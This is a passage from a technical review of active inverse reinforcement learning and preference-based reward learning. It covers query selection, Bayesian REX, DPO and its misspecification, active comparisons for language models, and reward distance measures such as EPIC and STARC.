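| Starting cell | P(right), reward at cell 3 | P(right), reward at cell 1 | Entropy of the predicted action | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 1.00 bit | 0.12 bits |
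| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.00 bit | 0.38 bits |

From cell 2, a step right raises the probability of the first candidate from 50% to 85%, and a step left lowers it to 15%. Either step reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.62. From cell 1, the probability moves only to 71% or 30%. The predicted action is equally uncertain in both cells, but in cell 1 much more of that uncertainty comes from the expert's own randomness.

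Longer demonstrations also give information about the states they pass through. A two-step demonstration starting in cell 1 gives 0.33 bits, because it often includes a step from cell 2. One starting in cell 2 gives 0.45 bits.

### Whole trajectories and the jail cell

Driving for a few minutes is easier for a driver than labeling hundreds of separate moments. In 2023, Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a way to choose where such a demonstration should start. Their program picks the state from which the expert's predicted actions have the highest total entropy.

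Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can prevent learning altogether. Their 6 × 6 grid contains mud, water and lava with unknown penalties, and a jail cell the agent can never leave. All five actions have the same effect in jail, so a Boltzmann-rational expert picks among them at random. Each choice there has an entropy of 2.32 bits, the maximum for five actions, but gives no information about the penalties. The program asked for a demonstration from the jail every time. Two criteria based on information gain found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

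Asking for whole trajectories is not always the best use of an expert's time. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one trajectory was more useful than one state, but less useful than about the same number of states chosen separately. The better choice depends on how long the expert takes to answer each kind of question.

### Learning the reward or improving the apprentice

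Bajgar and colleagues' first criterion, Reward-EIG, is the expected information gain about the reward. It suits someone who wants to know what motivates an animal or a driver. But an apprentice using it may ask for demonstrations to learn exactly how bad lava is, even after it has learned to avoid lava.

The second criterion, PAC-EIG, is meant to produce a "probably approximately correct" apprentice, one whose regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Regret is the difference between the best possible expected total reward and the apprentice's.

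Information about total regret would be the wrong measure for choosing demonstrations. Suppose a safe action is worth 0 and two risky ones are worth 50 and −100, but the program doesn't know which risky action is which. The apprentice takes the safe action, so its regret is certainly 50. One answer from the expert could help the apprentice a great deal, even though there is no uncertainty about the regret to reduce.

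PAC-EIG instead compares the apprentice's action with every alternative in every state. It puts each comparison into one of three classes:

- the alternative is no better
- it is better by less than ε(1 − γ)
- it is better by at least ε(1 − γ)

The program requests the demonstration that should give the most information about these classes. In the example, the risky action that belongs in the third class is still unknown, so a demonstration is worth requesting. In the earlier example, where "left" is certainly better, the class is already known, so requesting a demonstration for that state has no value.

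As long as no policy meets the PAC condition, at least one state offers a minimum amount of information. The total uncertainty is finite, so the process must eventually end. For S states and A actions, Bajgar and colleagues prove that the expected number of demonstrations is at most

$$\frac{4\ln(3)\,A^3(A-1)^4S^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}$$

For their 10 × 10 grid, with A = 5, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about nine trillion. The best method in the experiment needed about 50. The theorem is useless for setting a budget, but it rules out getting stuck as in the jail example. It assumes that the expert is Boltzmann-rational with a known β. Bajgar and colleagues describe their guarantee as the first for active IRL with noisy experts, although *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) had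 already given a sample-complexity bound for a different active method.

The experiments also included ActiveVaR, a 2018 method that queries the state from which the apprentice could lose most in a bad case. It can attribute a loss to the wrong state. Suppose one action in the first state gives a reward of 2 and the other −2, and both lead to a second state, where one action gives 10 and the other −10. The program has no information about which action is better in either state. With γ = 0.9, the apprentice could lose 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR queries the first. If the answer reveals the better action there, the expected loss, averaged over the two starting states, falls from 10.5 to 9.5. An answer about the second state would have reduced it to 1.

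ActiveVaR nevertheless roughly matched both information criteria, which beat the other methods, on 8 × 8 grids with random rewards and every starting state equally likely. The 10 × 10 grids had only two possible starting states, which made many cells nearly irrelevant. On these grids, a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the apprentice visits it reached zero regret by the 50th question and did much better than ActiveVaR and Reward-EIG. Unweighted PAC-EIG performed about as well as those two, so most of the gain came from ignoring states the apprentice seldom visits.

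### Choosing the environment

Changing the environment can remove the ambiguity caused by shaping, which no choice of starting state can do. For example, swapping the corridor's controls distinguishes an expert who likes cell 3 from one who dislikes pressing "left". A robotics lab can make similar changes by altering an object's friction or mass.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method for choosing among a fixed set of environments that share a reward but have different dynamics. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment P, a matrix H_P measures how strongly the expert's behaviour there depends on each combination of weights. Combinations that don't affect behaviour, such as shaping, get a value of zero. If H_k is the sum of these matrices over the first k demonstrations, the information gain of P is

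$$g_k(P) = \big\| H_k^{-1/2}\, H_P\, H_k^{-1/2} \big\|$$

with the inverse taken only over the combinations that some available environment reveals. For example, suppose the program has collected 10 units of information about one weight and 1 unit about another. An environment that offers 4 more units about the first weight scores 4/10 = 0.4. An environment that offers 1 unit about the second scores 1/1 = 1, so the program chooses it.

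H_P depends on the true reward, which the program doesn't know yet. The method therefore has two phases:

1. Cycle through all the environments until the reward estimate is reliable enough to compute useful scores.
2. Request each further demonstration in the environment with the highest estimated score, and update the reward after each one.

The transfer error is the reward lost by using the policy that is best under the learned reward instead of the one that is best under the true reward. After n demonstrations, the error in the worst available environment is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. This rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available, though the length of the first phase depends on that number.

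In an unseen environment, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This term comes from weights that affect behaviour in that environment but in none of the available ones. For instance, if every available corridor has normal controls, the program can't learn how the expert would act with swapped controls. Only a more varied set of environments can reduce this term.

In an experiment with 100 mazes, active selection from the first round reached the same accuracy with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The theorem doesn't cover this version, which omits the first phase. The two-phase version used cycling for a third of its demonstrations and caught up only after about 60.

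The program often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The simulated expert then moved at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach had the same reward. A real person might stop or keep trying to get through a wall, so the saving could be smaller with people.

Actively selecting environments made no difference when they all revealed the same information. In a set of ten that differed unevenly, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.126 with active selection, 0.196 with cycling through the set and 0.244 with a single fixed environment.

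### Counting the planning calls

To score a question directly, the program has to work out what it would infer from each possible answer. Suppose it can ask about any state of the 144-state grid, each question has four possible answers, and each full inference takes 1,000 planning calls. There are then 576 answers to evaluate. The table shows the computation needed to choose one question.

| How the program scores questions | Planning calls | At 11 milliseconds each | At ten minutes each |
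|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain from stored posterior samples | 0 | no planning time | no planning time |
| Expected value gain, one new policy per answer | 576 | 6 seconds | 4 days |
| A full new inference for every answer | 576,000 | 1.8 hours | 11 years |

Computing information gain requires no further planning because each posterior sample already comes with its action values, which give the probability of any simulated demonstration. The 2024 workshop version used 20 sampled rewards and two simulated trajectories from each for every starting state. Scoring took about 6 seconds per question, while sampling the posterior took 20 seconds.

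Expected value gain takes longer to compute because the program must find the apprentice's new policy after every answer. In a driving simulation, Cohn and colleagues found that scoring a question this way took about 200 times as long as with the method of Lopes and colleagues. When there were less than about three seconds per decision, the faster method found better questions because it could score many more. A combination of the two did at least as well as either at every time limit. It ranked 16 random questions by the fast score, then spent the remaining time computing the slow score for the best ones.

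After the demonstrator actually answers, the learner still has to compute a new posterior. On a 100-state grid, Lopes and colleagues needed about 12,000 planning calls to do this with a random walk. They reduced the number to 70 by climbing to the best-fitting reward in 50 steps and taking 20 samples around it, though this method can miss other rewards that fit equally well. ValueWalk avoids the planning calls, but Bajgar and colleagues still needed up to five minutes per question with it on the 10 × 10 grid.

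If the reward class is a finite list, the program can plan for each reward once and afterwards update only the probabilities, as Cohn and colleagues did. For 1,000 rewards, at ten minutes of simulation each, the planning takes about a week. But a list drawn from a continuous class can become too coarse after many demonstrations, when one or two rewards may hold nearly all the probability without being close to the true reward.

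### When fewer demonstrations are worth the computation

In the maze experiment, each round of reward estimation took 100 gradient steps, with one planning call per step for every distinct maze used so far. If 20 rounds use 20 different mazes, this adds up to 21,000 calls. Computing policies for all 100 mazes after each round adds another 2,000. Collecting one demonstration in each of the 100 mazes and fitting the reward once takes about 10,000 calls. Active selection therefore needs 80 fewer demonstrations but about 13,000 more planning calls.

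In these small mazes, a planning call takes about 1.2 million multiplications, so the extra calls take about 16 seconds at a billion multiplications per second. If each call were a ten-minute reinforcement learning run, the extra calls would take 90 days.

The exchange saves money if

$$\text{demonstrations saved} \times \text{cost of each} \;>\; \text{extra planning calls} \times \text{cost of each}$$

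Suppose active selection needs 20 demonstrations instead of 60, and each takes an expert ten minutes. This saves the expert 6.7 hours. Updating after every demonstration takes 19 more inferences than fitting once at the end. At five minutes per inference, that adds about an hour and a half of computation, which is almost certainly worth it.

With the ten-minute simulator and 200 planning calls per inference, the 19 extra inferences take 633 hours. To justify them, an hour of the expert's time would have to cost about 95 times as much as an hour on the machine. A surgeon's time may cost that much, but the surgeon would also have to wait 33 hours between demonstrations for each inference to finish.

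Asking for demonstrations in batches helps with both problems. Four batches of five need only three extra inferences, or 100 hours, and the break-even ratio falls to 15. The program chooses all five questions in a batch before it has any of the answers, so the questions may overlap and it may need a few more demonstrations. Choosing every demonstration in advance needs no extra inferences but is less reliable. In the maze experiment, a version that did this was less accurate than one that cycled through the mazes.

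## Learning from comparisons, which need no planning to score a reward

Active IRL can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but inference runs again after each new one, which can take hundreds of planning calls. Learning from comparisons between finished trajectories avoids these calls, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only each trajectory's total reward.

Comparisons can also distinguish rewards that demonstrations can't. In the three-cell corridor, a reward of 1 for being in cell 3 and a penalty for stepping left can produce identical behaviour. Suppose a person compares two trajectories that both end with a step right, one through cells 1, 2 and 3 and the other through cells 1, 2 and 1. With the reward for cell 3, the person prefers the first trajectory with probability 0.73, as before. With the penalty, the totals are 0 and −1.71, and that probability is 0.85. Enough answers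 will therefore show which reward is correct.

This works only if people judge a trajectory by the rewards along it. Someone who cares about cell 3 might instead judge each step by how far it falls short of the best available step. That person would choose the first trajectory with probability 0.85, and the program would wrongly infer that they dislike stepping left.

### Bayesian REX

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, used comparisons to sample rewards for Atari games. Standard Bayesian IRL would have had to train a game-playing agent for every proposed reward, which took more than 10 hours on a Titan V GPU. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), works as follows:

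1. Rank a set of demonstrations. For each game they used 12 mediocre ones, which give 66 pairs.
2. Train a network that turns each screen into 64 features. It learns to predict the rankings, the action taken between two screens, the next screen and the time between two screens, and to reconstruct the current screen.
3. Freeze the features φ and make the reward a weighted sum of them, wᵀφ(s).
4. Add up the features along each demonstration once. A random walk over w then needs only these totals.

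Scoring a new reward takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications and 66 evaluations of the Bradley-Terry formula. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes, or 3 milliseconds per sample, on a laptop without using its GPU. Standard Bayesian IRL would take 114 years to evaluate 100,000 proposals if each planning call took 10 hours.

The speed depends partly on freezing the features, because if every proposal could change the whole network, the program would have to run all the demonstrations through it again each time. With the features frozen, the posterior covers only uncertainty about the 64 weights. If the features leave out something the player cares about, the samples won't show it.

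Brown and colleagues then trained one agent per game on the average of 200,000 sampled rewards. In all five games, the agent scored higher on average than the best demonstration. It averaged 391 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 735 in Seaquest, where the best demonstration scored 600. An agent can outperform its demonstrators because the rankings show which differences between demonstrations are improvements.

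The rankings came from the true game scores, so they contained none of the errors people would make. Good demonstrations can also be more informative than comparisons. In small gridworlds with more than five optimal demonstrations, Bayesian IRL did significantly better than Bayesian REX, which had to create its own comparisons by ranking random behaviour below the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues found that Bayesian REX always did better when the demonstrations were suboptimal but ranked.

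The posterior samples also give a quick way to check a trained policy. As with successor features, multiplying the policy's feature totals by each sampled weight vector gives its predicted returns. The table shows results for Breakout, with the last column giving the 5th percentile after the experimenters ranked two more trajectories, one from each of the last two policies.

| Policy | True score | Predicted mean | 5th percentile | 5th percentile after two more rankings |
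|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early training checkpoint | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Late training checkpoint | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

A policy that never releases the ball survives for a long time and collects a small predicted reward at every step, so its predicted mean is higher than the late checkpoint's. The 5th percentile doesn't reliably expose the problem, since it places this useless policy above the early checkpoint and the best policy last. Adding two more rankings corrects both errors. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing also had a high predicted mean, but its 5th percentile of −1,557 revealed the problem without any new rankings.

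### Training policies between rounds of questions

Comparisons reduce the number of planning calls from one per candidate reward to one at the end. However, the resulting policy may do things that appear in none of the trajectories people have compared, as it did in Breakout. Getting comparisons of the new behaviour and learning from them requires another round of policy training. The cost then becomes

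$$C_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{rounds}} \times C_{\text{plan}} + N_{\text{answers}} \times C_{\text{answer}}$$

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proposes a method for agents that act over many steps. In each round, the method fits reward weights to a person's past comparisons and draws a random reward from a normal distribution around that estimate. It then trains a policy on the random reward and asks the person to compare a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. The random rewards make the agent try behaviour that would be good under rewards the comparisons have not ruled out.

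They also prove a guarantee for a version that ignores the estimate when drawing rewards and only explores. With d reward weights, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best policy grows as d³/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many training runs.

Another version reduces human effort by delaying its questions. It collects pairs of trajectories until they contain enough new information, then picks the most useful pairs by D-optimal design, a standard statistical method that maximizes the determinant of the information matrix and so shrinks the region of plausible reward weights. People can then answer all the questions in parallel. In a simulated pole-balancing task with artificial answers, this version was competitive with reinforcement learning on the true reward and needed far fewer answers than the version that asked a question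 every round.

It still trains a policy in every round. At ten minutes per training run, 200 rounds take about 33 hours, no matter how few questions the program asks. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and kept training short in their experiment, with 30 steps of PPO per round.

### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same approach to language models. People compare two responses to a prompt, a reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The last stage takes a lot of computation because the language model has to keep generating new responses.

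*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model on the comparisons directly, with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. RLHF usually maximises the expected reward minus η times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy π has moved from the original model π_ref. For a prompt x and response y, the best policy is

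$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\eta}}{Z(x)}$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \eta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \eta \log Z(x)$$

Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible response. But a comparison depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts π to make people's choices as likely as possible.

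For example, suppose the original model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards differ by 1 and η = 0.5. The best policy makes the better response e² = 7.4 times as likely as the other, so the better response has a probability of 0.88. Conversely, a policy with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 implies a reward difference of 0.5 × log 7.4 = 1. ValueWalk and IQ-Learn use the same idea to recover a reward from action values. DPO's formula is simpler because it treats a whole response as one action, so there are no next states to average over.

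The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. Real language models can't, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, proved that in that case DPO returns the closest reward that the model's policies can express, where "closest" depends on which pairs people compared.

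The paper illustrates the problem with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so raising the first response's probability lowers the second's. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, and η = 1, DPO sets θ close to 1, because that value matches how often people prefer the first response to the third.

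| Response | True reward | Original policy | DPO | Reinforcement learning on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Second | 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Third | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

DPO makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward, even though the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. A separate reward model could learn all three rewards from the few comparisons that include the second response. Reinforcement learning would then set θ to about −1.

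A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, so the example doesn't show how much harm this does in a large language model. Gopalan and colleagues propose a corrected method, AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss to let it represent more rewards. AuxDPO consistently beat DPO at matching held-out human preferences.

### Scoring three possible questions

Choosing the pairs well reduces the number of answers needed. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) tested this with continuous trajectories in a driving simulator. Their program constructs two trajectories that obey the car's dynamics, chosen so that the answer is expected to rule out the largest volume of reward weights. The program learned the reward faster than methods that chose questions passively or only selected from existing trajectories.

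For a question with possible answers q, the expected volume removed is

$$V = 1 - \sum_q \big(\mathbb{E}_R[P(q \mid R)]\big)^2$$

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that two identical trajectories maximise this score, even though comparing them reveals nothing. They recommend expected information gain instead, which, as with demonstrations, excludes the uncertainty that comes from the person's own randomness.

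To see the difference in the corridor, suppose the reward is 1 in either cell 3 or cell 1, with equal probability, and the program can ask about three pairs of trajectories.

| Cells visited by each trajectory | P(first preferred), reward at cell 3 | P(first preferred), reward at cell 1 | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 bits |
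| 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.500 | 0.16 bits |
| 3, 3, 3 or 1, 2, 1 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.497 | 0.60 bits |

The trajectories in the first pair visit the same cells in reverse order, so they have equal totals under both rewards. Volume removal still ranks this pair tied for first and the most useful pair last. Information gain selects the third pair. The probability that the reward is at cell 3 rises from 50% to 89% if the person prefers the first trajectory in that pair, and falls to 5% if they prefer the second.

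Neither score requires planning. Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 pairs of random trajectories in advance and chose each question from that set. With 100 sampled rewards, scoring the whole set takes 50 million probability calculations. The program can also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when the highest result is negative. With a penalty of 0.2 bits per question, it would ask about the third pair but not the second.

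Volume removal often works in practice because the optimiser gets stuck at a useful question before it finds the useless one. But in four simulated tasks, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers. The methods were also tested with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot. Participants answered 15 questions from each method and found the information-gain questions significantly easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour optimised for the rewards learned from those questions.

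*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same advantage, with most of the reduction in wrong answers coming in the early questions. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) chooses several questions at once to shorten the time spent generating each one. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, by Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, replaces the weighted sum of features with a more flexible model.

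### Online learning with a language model

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) ran the most ambitious test so far of active comparisons in language models. They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. They used another 1,000 prompts to choose settings and a further 1,000 for the final evaluation.

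The reward model starts from the same network as the language model. To measure uncertainty, it uses 100 small added networks that all receive the same internal representation of a response. Each one adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trained network. The random networks tend to keep the predictions different where there is little data. Together, the 100 added networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

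The online loop has five steps:

1. Take 64 prompts and generate 16 responses to each with the current language model.
2. Consider the 120 possible pairs for each prompt. Choose the pair for which the 100 networks disagree most about the probability that the first response wins, as measured by the variance.
3. Collect the 64 answers and update the main reward model and each of the small networks.
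4. Update the language model slightly towards responses that the reward model favours, while keeping it close to a running average of its earlier parameters.
5. Repeat with the next 64 prompts.

This variance would also select the third pair in the corridor example. Its values for the three pairs are 0, 0.05 and 0.17.

Small updates let the models learn from fresh comparisons without the repeated computation of periodic retraining, the usual alternative. Asghari and colleagues tested a version of periodic retraining that, after every 400 batches (25,600 answers), retrained the reward model and language model from their starting points on all the answers so far. Over 200,000 answers, this processes about 4.6 times as many answers as training once at the end. Retraining twice as often would raise the factor to about 8.7.

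In earlier online methods, performance collapsed after some number of batches. In step 4, the language model's update for a response is proportional to the estimated probability that the response beats the alternative, minus one half. Adding a small positive number to this difference for every response prevented the collapse without requiring a lower learning rate.

With fewer than 20,000 answers, the full method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000, a measured reduction of more than tenfold. Ordinary RLHF here means collecting all the comparisons from the original model and training once. Online updating without the uncertainty estimates also did much better than this baseline, so active selection accounts for only part of the reduction.

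The reported saving of 1,000 times is an extrapolation. It compares a million answers for the new method with a billion for ordinary RLHF, which are 5 and 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment. The calculation fits the win rate after n answers to the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

with a and b fitted separately for each method. The curve assumes that both methods' win rates against the original model eventually approach 100%. If the online method levelled off earlier, the saving would be smaller.

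The measured saving comes from simulated preferences. The simulator scored each response with a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, then drew each preference using the Bradley-Terry probabilities for those scores. The final win rates came from the same simulator. Real people may be less consistent or may change their standards during the experiment.

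Needing fewer answers doesn't seem to require generating more text. The plain online version generates 32 responses per answer, 16 for the labelled prompt and 16 for another prompt used only in training. If the full method follows the same schedule, 20,000 answers require 640,000 responses. Ordinary RLHF generates four responses per answer, two for the comparison and two more during training, so 200,000 answers require 800,000 responses.

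Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the language model without a reward model, as DPO does. This worked somewhat better than ordinary RLHF but was not competitive with their online method. An explicit reward model therefore seems worth the computation when the goal is to need fewer human answers.

### Other ways to estimate uncertainty and explore

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, replace the collection of networks with a Laplace approximation. After training, they model the plausible weights as a normal distribution centred on the trained ones. The distribution is narrower in directions where the loss curves more sharply. The matrix of curvatures would be far too large for a whole language model, so they compute it only for the last layer, which has about 512 weights.

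Their program picks a promising response, then picks a rival by combining two scores. One is higher for stronger rivals, and the other is higher when the outcome of the comparison is more uncertain. They tested it on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, using another reward model in place of human raters.

Averaged over three runs, the best mixture predicted 59.7% of held-out preferences correctly after 1,400 comparisons, compared with 56.1% for randomly sampled pairs. In a single run with 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. Random sampling was less accurate with the larger dataset, so variation between runs may account for much of the second gap. Cercola and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy, not whether a policy trained on it would be better.

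How the two responses are chosen also affects how much the program learns from comparing them. Some exploration methods favour responses whose rewards might be high, then draw both responses from the same policy. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how this can fail with one response of reward 1 and two of reward 0. The program's estimates of how the two bad responses compare with the good one may be uncertain, which leads it to favour the bad ones. It then compares them with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the good response.

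They prove that, for one such method, this can continue for e^(r_max/η)/2 rounds with probability at least 16%, where r_max is the largest reward the program considers possible. If r_max is 20 times η, that is about 240 million rounds. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the newest policy with one from the policy before it. They prove that this removes the exponential dependence on r_max/η in a simplified setting without prompts.

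### Near-ties and unreliable answers

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues for asking people about pairs of responses with nearly equal rewards, even though their answers are almost random. The aim is to learn which response is better in every pair, so the program should concentrate on pairs whose winner is still unknown.

They compute a confidence interval for each pair's reward difference. If the whole interval is above zero, the winner is known, even if the interval is wide. If a narrow interval includes zero, the program still needs more answers. The greedy version of their method asks about the pair with the highest value of

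$$\text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated difference}|$$

This rule would not select the useless pair in the corridor, because its difference is 0 under both candidate rewards and its interval therefore has no width. The third pair's difference is either 3 or −2, so its estimate is 0.5 and its half-width is 2.5. It has the highest score of the three pairs.

The rule can disagree with information gain later in learning. Suppose the difference is equally likely to be −0.2 or 0.4 for one pair, and 1 or 3 for another. The rule selects the first pair because its winner is unknown. Information gain selects the second because the answer helps determine the size of the difference, providing 0.072 bits compared with 0.016 for the first pair.

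Zhao and Jun illustrate the possible saving with d unrelated pairs, one with a reward difference of ε and the rest with a difference of 1. A method that only reduces the widest interval needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove a lower limit on the number of answers any method needs to meet their goal. The main term in the bound for a more elaborate version of their algorithm is within a constant factor of that limit, though the factor grows with the largest reward difference.

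In tests on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, rewards learned with the greedy rule predicted held-out choices better than those learned with five alternatives. The experiment trained only a linear reward on fixed features from Gemma 2, with 50 questions per batch. Using these rewards to pick one response from each set of eight also tended to give better responses, as scored by two other reward models, but some confidence intervals included zero.

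People also label near-ties least reliably, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. With a reward difference of 0.1, a person chooses the better option only 52.5% of the time. If the answers are independent, it takes about 1,100 of them for the majority to be right with 95% probability. With a difference of 1, it takes about ten. The 1/ε² term in Zhao and Jun's result accounts for the extra answers that near-ties require.

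Real people may find near-ties harder than the model assumes. In Bıyık and colleagues' study, participants reported that they couldn't tell some of the volume-removal options apart. Zhao and Jun's test cannot measure this effect because its dataset contains one fixed answer for each pair.

Bias is a worse problem than random error. Suppose raters unconsciously add 0.2 to the value of longer responses. They will still usually choose a shorter response that is better by 2, but if it is better by only 0.1, they will choose the longer one more often than not. Collecting more answers will then only raise the probability the program assigns to the wrong response being better. Concentrating comparisons on near-ties therefore makes the learned reward more sensitive to small biases.

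Whether near-ties are worth resolving depends on what the reward is for. A policy that picks the worse of two nearly tied responses loses very little reward, so someone who only wants good behaviour can leave many near-ties unresolved. But if a near-tie is the only evidence about a feature that matters more in other situations, it may be worth collecting many answers to resolve it.

People can also be allowed to answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold for the smallest difference that people notice. With the threshold set to 1, the model predicts that people will give this answer 46% of the time when two trajectories have equal total rewards and 10% of the time when the totals differ by 3. The answer is therefore evidence of a near-tie, and the program can move on without asking hundreds of people to choose between the two trajectories.

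## Ranking learned rewards without training a policy on each

Reward searches and rounds of comparisons often produce several learned rewards to choose from. The direct test is to train a policy on each reward and judge the policy's behavior, but this requires at least one planning call per reward. With ten-minute simulator runs and five random seeds per reward, testing 40 rewards takes about 33 hours.

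The direct test can also fail a correct reward when training goes wrong, and it can pass a bad one, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

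### Distances between reward functions

If the true reward is known, as it is in a benchmark, a program can compare the learned reward with it directly. The raw reward values are a poor basis for this comparison because of shaping. For example, the corridor's true reward and its shaped version have a correlation of only 0.13.

Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first converts each reward to a standard form:

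$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from a chosen distribution. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving state s, the first term falls and the third rises by the same amount, so the change cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance does not depend on the rewards' scale, and it is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

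When rewards depend only on the state reached, ρ is simply the correlation between the two rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to evaluate rewards from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a description.

EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances that does. One version picks any fixed policy π, computes its values V under the reward, and uses

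$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big] - V^{\pi}(s)$$

It then scales each result to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. This removes differences due to shaping, scale, or moving reward among possible next states without changing its average. Computing the value function V for one fixed policy requires no planning.

In the corridor, let π always step right. The true reward, which is 1 in cell 3, then becomes 0 for every step right and −0.81, −1.71 and −0.90 for stepping left from cells 1, 2 and 3. The table compares four learned rewards with the true one. For EPIC, every combination of cell, action and next cell is equally likely.

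| Learned reward | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in cell 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The penalties above for pressing "left" | 0.66 | 0 |
| 1 in cell 2 and 1 in cell 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 in cell 1 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The penalties for pressing "left" rank all policies in this corridor exactly as the true reward does, so their STARC distance from it is 0. Their EPIC distance is above 0 because EPIC accounts for possible changes to the environment, and these penalties would send the agent to the wrong end if the controls were swapped. STARC is therefore the better choice if the agent will stay in the same environment, and EPIC if the environment may change.

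The third reward shows why it isn't enough to check that the expert's policy is optimal. "Always step right" is optimal under this reward, but so is moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3. Starting from cell 3, moving back and forth earns 5.26 under the true reward, while staying there earns 10.

Unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart on both scales, which is half the distance between two perpendicular vectors of length 1. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) instead gives 0.5 for such rewards.

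### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that if an agent follows the best policy for reward B, its loss under reward A is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

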